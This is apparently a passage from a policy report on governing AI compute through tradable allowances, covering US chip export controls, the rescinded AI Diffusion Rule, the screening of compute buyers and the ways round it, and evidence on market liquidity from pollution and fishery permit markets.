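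Adding up the harms seems fairer, though it makes the choice of safest holder depend on reports that nobody can check. On the current reports, R is the safest, with a total of 20. If P claimed that R would do it 15 units of harm instead of 10 units of good, R's total would rise to 45 and P would become the safest at 40.

If the states kept separate lists, a buyer that P refused could go to Q. If the danger depends on the most capable system anyone sells, P's refusal does not reduce it once Q has made the sale, and P's companies have lost the business. In García-Alonso and Hartley's model, each exporting government cares about its own companies' profits as well as its security, so the prospect of losing a sale to another exporter tempts it to approve the sale itself.

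States might find it easier to agree on whom to exclude. P, Q and R would probably all refuse a terrorist group, and a common list could work for holders that everyone fears. It would not work for the great powers and their companies, which are the largest buyers.

Recent disputes over chips resemble this example. Chinese officials see an injury in export restrictions that American officials consider protective. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that buyers would divert them to China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that harms Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Days earlier, a reporter had asked the ministry about a Chinese university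 said to have bought Nvidia's H200 chips despite American controls. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she did not know about the purchase but objected to America's "discriminatory lists", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

### Whose lead would be safer

Anthropic argues in detail in a policy paper that democracies should lead in compute. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest others, which limits repression, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also expects a lead in AI to become a military lead. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that, with stricter controls,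 America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

The point about enforcers, which is much the same as Davidson and colleagues' point about soldiers, applies to every government. Elections, courts and a free press make democratic leaders less likely to abuse such power. But those protections depend partly on officials who can refuse an unlawful order, and AI might replace those officials. The case for a democratic lead is therefore stronger if many institutions within the democracies share the compute than if one company or one office holds most of it.

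Some of Anthropic's other evidence is about how developers behave. Its paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. That may be a good reason to charge those developers more for compute today, but they could remove that reason by testing and publishing more, whatever their government wants.

Amodei repeated the argument in a September 2026 essay, writing that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown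 plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

Some Chinese researchers rank the holders in the opposite order. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in September that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone and that Anthropic was the last company that should control it. Liu compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that comments from China's technology community were overwhelmingly supportive. Open release would stop one company from keeping the best AI to itself, but would also give it to people every state would want to exclude.

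Each side also doubts the other's sincerity. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributes Amodei's proposals to commercial and competitive motives, and Stan quotes a Tsinghua University researcher who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. An argument can serve a company's interests and still be right, however. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts who look for motives in balance sheets and polls often miss how sincerely Americans hold these beliefs. If observers can't agree on why the head of a company published an essay, a regulator is very unlikely to be able to establish what a government would do with a more powerful model than any it has had.

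Other critics think that pursuing a lead is itself dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But Bauschard asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that America would still control AI that powerful. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticizes the view that the race is zero-sum and that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins.

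A rival might have reason to attack even a peaceful leader. Suppose Q thinks there is a 10% chance that P will use a decisive lead to dominate it, and that Q would lose 1,000 if this happened. Q's expected loss is 100. If Q could prevent this by sabotaging P's data centres, and would lose 80 by doing so, including from retaliation, it would gain by attacking. Even if P has no hostile plans, Q has this reason to attack unless it believes the chance is below 8%. The harm from selling compute to P therefore depends partly on what other states believe about P.

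In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued the opposite, that evenly matched rivals are more dangerous than a clear lead. Anthropic's paper gives one reason. In a close race, companies release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Both views could be right, because a narrow gap encourages haste and a widening one gives the weaker side a reason to strike before it is too late. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to tell a regulator how large a lead would be safest.

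### Rules that look only at conduct

A regulator might regulate only what holders do instead of judging their aims. Inspectors cannot establish a holder's intentions, and an election or a change of owner can suddenly change its aims. Rules about conduct can also be the same for everyone, so rivals can accept them without conceding that they are the dangerous ones.

Amodei's own plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), relies on checks of this kind. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, to verify that it follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

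Rival governments have taken a small step in this direction. On September 13, 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Less than two weeks later, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders could agree to talk without settling who should be ahead, but agreeing on limits will be harder. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its access to compute.

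Companies and governments that still want to take account of aims usually use something they can observe instead, such as ownership. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic refuses to serve any company whose majority owners have their headquarters in a restricted region such as China. Such a rule is easy to apply but fairly crude. It would exclude a weather-forecasting company with 51% Chinese ownership and allow one with 49%, even if the same people ran both. A seller also can't use it to learn what an American customer intends.

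Conduct is also limited evidence of a holder's aims, because much AI work looks the same whatever its purpose. A company that trains a model to find software flaws may want to repair or exploit them. Anthropic's paper warns that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Inspectors have a good chance of catching slow, visible preparations, such as moving thousands of chips to a military site, but much less chance of stopping a holder that already has the model and only needs to give it a new instruction.

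## How compute buyers are screened and approved

The United States has tried to ration computing power by who the buyer is. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a worldwide rule on how many advanced chips each country and each kind of company could have. The department never enforced the rule, but it specifies in detail who may hold large amounts of compute, and a market in allowances could reuse much of it.

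### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, expected advanced models to help malicious users build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. It also expected these models to bring large economic and social benefits when vetted organizations used them under secure conditions. The bureau therefore set different limits for different buyers. The White House (2025) translated most of these limits into numbers of advanced chips.

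| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Based in the United States or one of 18 close allies, and using the chips there | None |
| "Universal" approved company, based in the United States or one of the 18 allies | Up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one other country, and 25% in all of them together |
| "National" approved company, based anywhere except an embargoed country | About 320,000 in each approved country by 2027 |
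| All other buyers in a country outside the 18 | About 50,000 between them, or 100,000 if their government signs an agreement with Washington |
| Buyer of a small quantity, outside the embargoed countries | About 1,700 a year without a licence |
| Based in China or another country under a US arms embargo | Applications normally refused |

An approved company's chips did not count against the limit for the country where it put them. A company with national approval could therefore hold more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in that country combined.

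To win approval under the regulation reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a company needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them. It could have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. It had to report investments and loans from embargoed countries, apart from very small stakes in companies listed on an allied stock exchange. It had to account for its advanced chips twice a year, and officials could inspect its records on site. A national applicant also had to name its customers and explain how it would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between its data centre and nearby secure servers.

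Even after approval, a company needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the 18 allies, or to rent chips to customers based elsewhere for such training. It could still let foreign customers query finished models.

The rule set quantity limits and a list of approved holders, but it allowed almost no trade in chips. An approved company could move chips between its own approved sites, but it needed separate permission to transfer them to anyone else.

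Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and a senior official told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

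Any scheme that ranks countries will draw the last of these complaints. Poland, a NATO member, was not among the 18 allies, so unapproved buyers there would have faced the same limit as buyers in countries with much weaker ties to the United States. Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether its checks on companies would have worked.

### Chip controls since then

Without the Diffusion Rule, the United States still requires licences for advanced chips going to China and some other destinations. Elsewhere it has relied more on what sellers know about their customers. Reed Smith (2025), a law firm, describes a May 2025 policy that emphasizes "catch-all" controls. Under these, a seller may need a licence because of who will use an item or for what purpose, including training AI models. Sellers who ask few questions will know little about their customers, and although American export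 law counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, prosecutors may struggle to prove it.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened its policy on chip exports to China. It began to judge licence applications for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, after normally refusing them. Exporters had to show that American customers would not go short, and sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to show that it had adequate security procedures. Only the requirement for security procedures depends on the individual buyer. The other conditions protect American supply or confirm what kind of chip is for sale.

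The newest change is the November 2026 licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. A buyer there needs a licence even if it has done nothing wrong, because other buyers there might pass chips on to China.

### From chips to models

In 2026, American controls extended to the models themselves. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework in which developers could ask whether a model's hacking ability made it a "covered frontier model". If it did, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

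Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all its customers.

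*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Similarly, if a regulator barred some users from a compute market, companies that rent out compute and had not recorded who their customers were might have to cut off everyone.

According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The government relented at the end of June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Officials also cleared Mythos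 5 for American organizations.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

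Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the United States now has a licensing system in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created one, but argues that the order against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

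The contrary case rests on the order's disclaimer and on the law. An analysis at Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. That may be right, but a company that expects a ruinous order if it refuses will still act as though it needs a licence. The government recalled Anthropic's models after they were on sale but limited OpenAI's before the general launch, so only OpenAI's case looks like approval in advance.

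### A procedure for approving buyers

Suppose a company applies to buy a thousand compute allowances for a large training run. The authority would first need to know who owns and controls the company.

Ownership percentages can understate an investor's control over an applicant. If a state investment fund owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the applicant, the fund controls the applicant because it can outvote everyone else at both levels, even though multiplying the stakes gives it only 36%. The authority should follow voting power through each layer until it reaches people or governments. It should also look at debt, as the Diffusion Rule did, since a lender can put pressure on a company without owning any of it. Share registers and loan agreements are good evidence of voting power and debt, but they don't record private understandings, such as a founder's promise to help a government,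 so the authority can only guess at those.

Banks make similar checks under "know your customer" rules, which require them to establish who their clients are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government extend the idea to cloud companies. Providers would check customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can control how much compute each customer gets and cut it off at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after delivery.

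Next, inspectors audit the applicant's safety and security. They can start with published safety ratings and RAND's security levels, but much of the evidence has to come from inside the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for applying rules to developers above a certain size, measured for example by spending on AI research, instead of to models above a certain amount of training compute. Training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, especially as methods change, and many risks arise from what a developer does internally. This approach suits an allowance market because a company may buy allowances before deciding what to train.

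Inspectors can test a company's current defences and read its monitoring records, but they can only guess how it will behave once it has more compute. The authority can reduce the guesswork by approving the purchase in stages. If a company wants 1,000 allowances, the authority might release 100, inspect the company again after it has used them, and then decide on the rest. This would also be fairer to new companies, which have no track record. The Diffusion Rule let them in by accepting a credible plan instead, but that meant trusting a promise about defences that did not yet exist.

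The authority then has to judge what the applicant will do with the compute. Existing export procedures suggest some ways to do this. An applicant for an AI chip licence under the Diffusion Rule had to submit a purchase order, and the bureau would normally license no more than the quantity ordered. Under a separate procedure for less powerful chips, applicants state whether the chips will go into a cluster, how powerful the whole cluster will be and whether outsiders will use it through the cloud. An inspector can check these answers against what is in the building. A company that says its chips will serve customers but has wired them together for one enormous training run would have to explain the discrepancy. There is much weaker evidence of why the company wants the model and what it will do with the model in two years.

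### Making the decision

Even a good screening process will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 100 companies apply and 10 of them are dangerous. Approving a safe company brings a net gain of 20 and approving a dangerous one a net loss of 150. If the authority approves them all, the result is

90 × 20 − 10 × 150 = 300

Now suppose that screening catches 8 of the 10 dangerous companies but also wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 safe ones. The authority approves the other 83, and the result is

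81 × 20 − 2 × 150 = 1,320

Screening more than quadruples the net gain, even though 9 of the 17 rejected companies were safe.

If each dangerous buyer would instead cause a loss of 1,000, the 83 approvals would bring a net loss of 380, and the authority should refuse everyone. With these numbers, screening is worthwhile only if that loss is below 810. For larger losses, the authority needs a better test, a smaller purchase limit or a tighter cap. All the inputs are hard to estimate. For example, nobody has a sample of known dangerous AI companies on which to measure how many an audit would catch.

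Approval also has to end when the facts it was based on change. A change of ownership, a serious security incident, a new data centre or a much larger purchase could each trigger a new check. Under the Diffusion Rule, a universal approved company had to give 180 days' notice before supplying chips to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. This notice lets the authority act before the chips move. Under a system of allowances, the authority could also freeze whatever the company had not yet used.

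### Ways around approval

A company that expects to fail screening may apply under another name. Under the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small buyers, for example, someone who set up ten apparently unconnected companies could have collected about 17,000 chips a year without a licence. The rule counted all deliveries to the same ultimate parent together, which would catch ten subsidiaries but not ten companies whose owners on paper were acting for someone else. Shared directors, addresses and lenders may reveal such a group, and so may the hardware, since chips for a large training run usually have to be wired together. A group that wanted chips to run copies of a finished model would be harder to find, because those chips can be kept in separate places.

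An unapproved user may not need to own chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers train models by remotely accessing American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In an allowance market, a data centre could pass every inspection and then rent its machines to anyone. One remedy is to require each large customer to hold its own allowances and get its own approval, and to make the data centre responsible for checking both.

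A customer could get around this by splitting a training run across, say, ten providers' data centres, saving the partly trained model at each one and continuing at the next. Each provider would handle only a modest job, and its know-your-customer checks would miss the full run unless a central register added up every customer's use. An approved company could also train a model for someone else and hand over the weights. The Diffusion Rule required cloud companies to ask certain customers whether they planned to send a model abroad, but the companies could seldom have verified the answer.

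A takeover transfers a company's allowances to a new owner without any sale of allowances. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that resale can undo a careful first allocation, and selling the whole company can have the same effect. The authority could require notice before a takeover and suspend the company's approval until it has checked the new owner. If the company had used 600 of its 1,000 allowances, the authority could freeze the other 400. It couldn't undo the training already done, so the new owner would still get the model unless the approval also covered transfers of weights. Control can also change gradually through many small share purchases, or without any purchase if new managers change the company's aims.

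Smuggling bypasses the approval process. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and never knowingly diverted chips. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", several sales away from anyone Nvidia had dealt with.

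Huang also described Nvidia's investigation of its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company where computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Whatever it finds, the episode suggests that inspectors need a right of entry before the sale, because the chips may already be somewhere else by the time a customer turns them away.

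Smuggled chips would do more damage to a compute market than to a system of export licences. Their owner would surrender no allowances, so the chips would increase total compute as well as put it in unapproved hands. An authority would have to count chips when they leave the factory and track them afterwards. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add to American controls on chip exports.

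### Who decides

Nvidia's experience is a reason not to leave approval to the seller, which loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away. A seller's managers should not be the only people who judge its customers.

A state that controls the supply of chips is more independent of the buyers, and it can enforce its decisions. American export law reaches many chips made abroad because their makers use American technology. But such a state has its own companies and rivals, and its policy may not last. The United States withdrew the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. Buyers would be slow to invest in the security such a rule required if they expected the next government to abandon it. Countries whose access to chips it restricted would have good reason to build or buy chips outside American control.

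*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organization set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. Each certified state would license and inspect its own developers. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states and refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs. The plan draws on civil aviation, where an international body audits governments' oversight of their airlines rather than inspecting every aircraft.

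Governments would find certification of whole countries easier to accept than foreign inspectors inside their leading AI companies, but it would work less well for judging a particular buyer. Suppose a certified country has nine careful developers and one careless one. Buyers elsewhere see the same certificate for all ten, and the country's regulator may hesitate to act against the careless one if it is the national champion. Certification helps least when the danger comes from the government itself, because that government would be issuing the approvals.

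Accredited auditors could supply the expertise that governments lack, and one audit could serve several authorities. But if the applicant chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the applicant. The authority could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list, charge applicants a standard fee and recheck a sample of the reports. Auditors would still struggle to judge whether a foreign military controls a buyer, because the best evidence often comes from intelligence agencies that will not share it.

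Auditors could gather evidence on safety and security, a national authority could check ownership and decide whether to approve the buyer, and an international body could review how the authority works. This would make it harder for rivals such as the United States and China to hide a lax approval at home, but it wouldn't make either government trust the other's decisions about its own military.

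### Incumbents and favourites

Large companies can bear the cost of approval more easily than small ones. If an audit costs $2 million, it adds 0.2% to a $1 billion purchase and 10% to a $20 million one. Established companies also have records to show and lawyers who know the officials. A regulator that wanted to avoid mistakes might approve the same few companies every year, which would protect them from competition and concentrate compute among them.

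Political favouritism may be a greater danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government with control over AI companies' access to revenue can extract concessions from them, perhaps for the public good at first and later to control speech. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving only one political party early access to a new model before an election. He also points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since trying to label it a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute, more than fear of the model, explains the June order. The evidence is circumstantial, and Conner accepts that the order may have been legitimate.

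Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that intervenes company by company without clear rules. Huang told the Senate that he had given $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom. The donation does not prove that anyone bought a favourable decision, but when officials publish neither their criteria nor their reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was corrupt.

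Published criteria would help applicants contest refusals. The Diffusion Rule listed what a universal applicant had to show, gave the bureau 30 days to decide on a complete application and barred it from adding requirements as a condition of approval. An applicant refused despite meeting every condition could point to the text. By contrast, the June letter to Anthropic gave the company almost nothing to answer. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner asks for mandatory disclosure and court review.

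Dangerous applicants can also read the published criteria and may use them to get approved. If publication allowed three more of the ten dangerous applicants in the earlier example to be approved, the net gain would fall from 1,320 to 870. An authority could reduce this loss by publishing the standards but not the details of every test, much as a tax office publishes the tax code without explaining how it chooses whom to audit.

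Appeals can also approve dangerous companies. Suppose six of the nine rejected safe companies win on appeal, adding 120 to the net gain. If one dangerous company also wins, that subtracts 150, so the appeals do more harm than good. In this example, appeals are worth having only if they bring out better evidence than the first decision used.

The most useful ways to reduce the incumbents' advantage are to exempt small purchases, charge fees that rise with the size of the purchase and approve companies without a record in stages, but companies that have already passed screening would still have an advantage. Favouritism is harder to limit, because a government can nearly always find a security reason for a decision and may be right to keep the evidence secret. A court whose judges hold security clearances could examine that evidence, but it would need to act quickly. Anthropic got Fable 5 back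 in less than three weeks, but a company that wins its appeal after six months has lost six months of computing time, and its rivals may have trained their next models.

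## What buyer approval does to market liquidity

When an authority refuses to let a company buy compute allowances, the seller must find another buyer or keep allowances it has less use for. If this happens often, the market becomes less liquid, meaning companies find it harder to buy or sell quickly without moving the price. Economists call a market thin when it has so few traders or trades that partners are hard to find and prices are unreliable.

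Approval can reduce a market's liquidity even when the authority makes good decisions. It shuts some buyers out, delays the others and raises their costs, and leaves buyers and sellers unsure whether their deals will go through.

### Fewer partners and higher costs

Ten firms can make 90 seller-to-buyer pairings, because each can sell to nine others. If only four of them may buy, each buyer still has nine possible sellers, so 36 pairings remain.

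Only some of these pairings would lead to a trade, since a firm sells only to one that values the allowances more than it does. If all ten firms value them differently, 45 of the 90 pairings would lead to a trade. Approving only the four firms with the highest values would preserve 30 of these, while approving only the four with the lowest values would preserve 6. The effect therefore depends heavily on which firms get approval.

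How much the cost of approval matters depends mainly on the gain from the trade, which is usually much smaller than the price. If a buyer values $20 million of allowances 10% more than the seller does, a $2 million audit uses up the whole gain. A company that needs approval only once can spread this cost over many purchases, but one that needs approval for each purchase may have to pay every time.

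Uncertainty about approval also discourages trade. Suppose a trade would create a gain of 12 and applying for approval costs 4. If approval is certain, the two companies are 8 better off in total. If the chance of approval is 50%, their expected net gain is 0.5 × 12 − 4 = 2, and if it is below a third, they will not apply. Montero (1998), in *Marketable pollution permits with uncertainty and transaction costs*, modeled a permit market with this kind of uncertainty to show how it affects the price of permits, the volume of trade and the total cost of controlling pollution.

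Robert Stavins described the general problem in a 1995 article for the magazine Resources. Transaction costs are the costs of making an exchange, such as finding a partner, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing the deal. They use up resources and prevent trades that would otherwise be worthwhile.

Suppose one company could sell six blocks of allowances to another, with gains from trade of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, or 210 in all. If approval, brokers and lawyers cost 25 a block, the companies trade only the first four. Those blocks create gains of 180, and the companies keep 80 after paying 100 in costs. They end up 130 worse off than if trading were free, because they also miss the gains of 30 from the last two blocks.

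Stavins found that the less flexible trader bears most of the burden of transaction fees, regardless of who pays them. In a compute market, that trader might be a small developer with a training run ready to start. Stavins was least confident about permit markets with few potential traders. Trading partners are easier to find in a larger market, and frequent trades give everyone better information.

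Transaction costs can also break the independence property of carbon markets, under which the first allocation has no effect on where allowances end up. Approval can break it more directly, because a company that is not allowed to buy can never have more than its first allocation. This would help a regulator who had allocated compute carefully and did not want resale to change the allocation, but it would also make the regulator's mistakes harder to correct.

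### The American record on approving trades

American pollution markets provide some evidence, although it mostly concerns approval of individual trades, not of buyers. In the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to let firms meet some air-pollution limits by trading reductions. The policy had four parts:

- Netting let a firm add a new source of pollution to a plant without meeting the strictest limits, if it cut emissions from another source there.
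- Offsets let a firm open a new source in an area with poor air, if it obtained larger cuts from existing sources.
- Bubbles let a firm add up the limits for the existing sources in a plant and meet the total however it liked.
- Banking let a firm save reductions for later.

Hahn and Hester's *The Market for Bads* (1987) estimated the policy's results through 1985. Firms had used netting about 8,000 times, saving about $4 billion. The 42 bubbles approved by the federal government had saved about $300 million, and roughly 90 approved by states had saved $135 million. Firms had also made about 2,000 offset trades. Nearly all the savings came from trades within individual firms, so total control costs remained billions of dollars higher than necessary.

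Hahn (1989), in *Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems*, separated the trades inside firms from those between them:

| | Trades inside one firm | Trades between firms |
|---|---|---|
| Netting | 5,000 to 12,000 | None |
| Offsets | 1,800 | 200 |
| Federally approved bubbles | 40 | 2 |
| State-approved bubbles | 89 | 0 |
| Banking | Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 20 |

Under the netting rules, a firm could use only its own reductions, so the netting figures are little help in explaining what kept firms from trading with each other. The offset and bubble figures are more useful, because firms could have bought reductions from others and seldom did.

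Approval was probably one reason. At first, every bubble needed federal approval as an amendment to a state's clean-air plan. In 1981 the EPA let New Jersey give final approval itself, and several other states later got the same power. The average federal bubble saved about $7 million and the average state bubble about $1.5 million. Only large savings may have justified the trouble of the federal process, or the states may have dealt with smaller plants. But none of the state bubbles involved two firms, so easier approval was not enough to create a market.

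Hahn and Hester also blamed poorly defined rights. Firms and regulators disagreed about how much a plant was entitled to emit, and therefore about how large a reduction it could sell. State rules often let regulators confiscate part of a banked credit or restrict its use, but regulators rarely lowered the limits in a plant's existing permit. A firm therefore risked losing some of its reductions if it offered them for sale.

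A compute cap could avoid the argument about entitlements by issuing a fixed number of allowances, but giving holders secure rights to them would be harder. If an authority can freeze a company's allowances after a takeover or a serious security failure, buyers will pay less for them and may keep fewer in reserve.

The approval rules on Wisconsin's Fox River were even more restrictive. In 1981 the state began letting paper mills and municipal treatment plants trade the right to discharge waste that uses up oxygen in the water. Early studies predicted savings of about $7 million a year, but Hahn found only one trade in the first six years. A buyer had to show that it needed the permits, which in practice limited purchases to new or growing plants and treatment plants that could not meet their limits. Firms could not trade just to cut operating costs, which is the main reason for having a permit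 market. The state also had to modify or reissue permits for each trade. Permits lasted five years, and nobody knew how a sale would affect their renewal.

According to the Resources article, these administrative requirements essentially eliminated the potential gains from trade. The market would have been thin anyway, because the state divided the firms into clusters of six or seven to prevent pollution from peaking at two points on the river. Even if buyers didn't have to justify their purchases, seven firms could form only 42 buyer-seller pairs.

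Liquidity also depends on demand. EPA's *Water Quality Trading Case Study* (2024) reports that Wisconsin set up new trading pilots in 1997, including one in the Fox and Wolf River basin and one in the Red Cedar River watershed, where the city of Cumberland met a tighter phosphorus limit by trading with farms. After the state adopted a numeric phosphorus standard in 2010, the prospect of stricter limits renewed interest in trading. A tight cap on compute would give companies a strong reason to trade, so they might put up with more paperwork than the paper mills did.

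### Markets without prior approval

In the 1980s, American oil refineries traded the right to add lead to gasoline while the government was phasing lead out. In 1983 and 1984, a refinery received rights to 1.1 grams of lead for each gallon of leaded gasoline it produced, and could sell any rights it did not use. *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets* (Kerr and Maré, 1998) reports that the EPA required no approval before a trade. The 300 to 400 potential traders made between 167 and 345 trades each quarter. According to Hahn, more than half of refineries took part in 1985 and traded about 15% of the lead rights used. In the EPA's air-pollution programme, firms had traded well below 1% of the emissions they could have traded.

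Even in this market, Kerr and Maré estimated that transaction costs had used up or prevented 10 to 20% of the potential gains, based on 87 refineries over eight quarters. Small refineries, and those with no sister refinery to trade with, were more likely to stay out. Refineries traded permits before the EPA had verified them, so buyers spent time checking the seller's reputation and sometimes the permits themselves. An official check can replace some of this private work. In a study of the Los Angeles smog market, *Designing More Efficient Markets*, Foster and Hahn (1995) found that detailed regulations and transaction costs had shaped trading. Kerr and Maré note that the study also found that credits officials had already certified sold for more than uncertified ones.

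The national market in sulfur dioxide, which began to apply to 61 electric utilities in 1995, also did not require prior approval of trades. Stavins (2005), in *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*, puts its savings at up to $1 billion a year, or 30 to 50% of the cost of the alternatives that Congress had considered. He thinks the lack of an approval requirement reduced uncertainty for utilities and administrative costs for the government, and that such requirements hampered the EPA's earlier programme.

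These comparisons support his advice but cannot show how much of the difference was due to approval. The lead and sulfur dioxide markets also had clearer rights and pollution that was easier to measure. Their regulators could do without approval partly because they had less reason to care who bought, so the success of a market in lead permits is weak evidence that a government could safely let anyone buy compute.

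### What restricting buyers costs

Fisheries provide better evidence on restricting who may buy. Many governments cap the total catch and let fishermen trade shares of it, but restrict the trade to protect small boats and coastal towns.

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, studied quota for Alaskan halibut and sablefish. Class A quota is almost unrestricted. A company or an individual may own it, lease it to others and use it on a boat of any size. With some exceptions, only individuals may buy the other classes, and they must be aboard when the fish are caught, on a boat of the right type and length. Another rule turned many small holdings into blocks that nobody may split, and limited how many blocks one person could own.

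Kroetz and colleagues compared the prices of restricted and unrestricted quota from 2000 to 2011, allowing for differences between years, seasons and fishing areas. For halibut quota outside the blocks, Class A sold for $2.63 a pound more than Class B, and for $5.24 more than Class D, which is for the smallest boats. Fishermen caught all the Class A halibut with the same kind of boat used for Class B, so the $2.63 seems to be what buyers would pay to avoid the restrictions.

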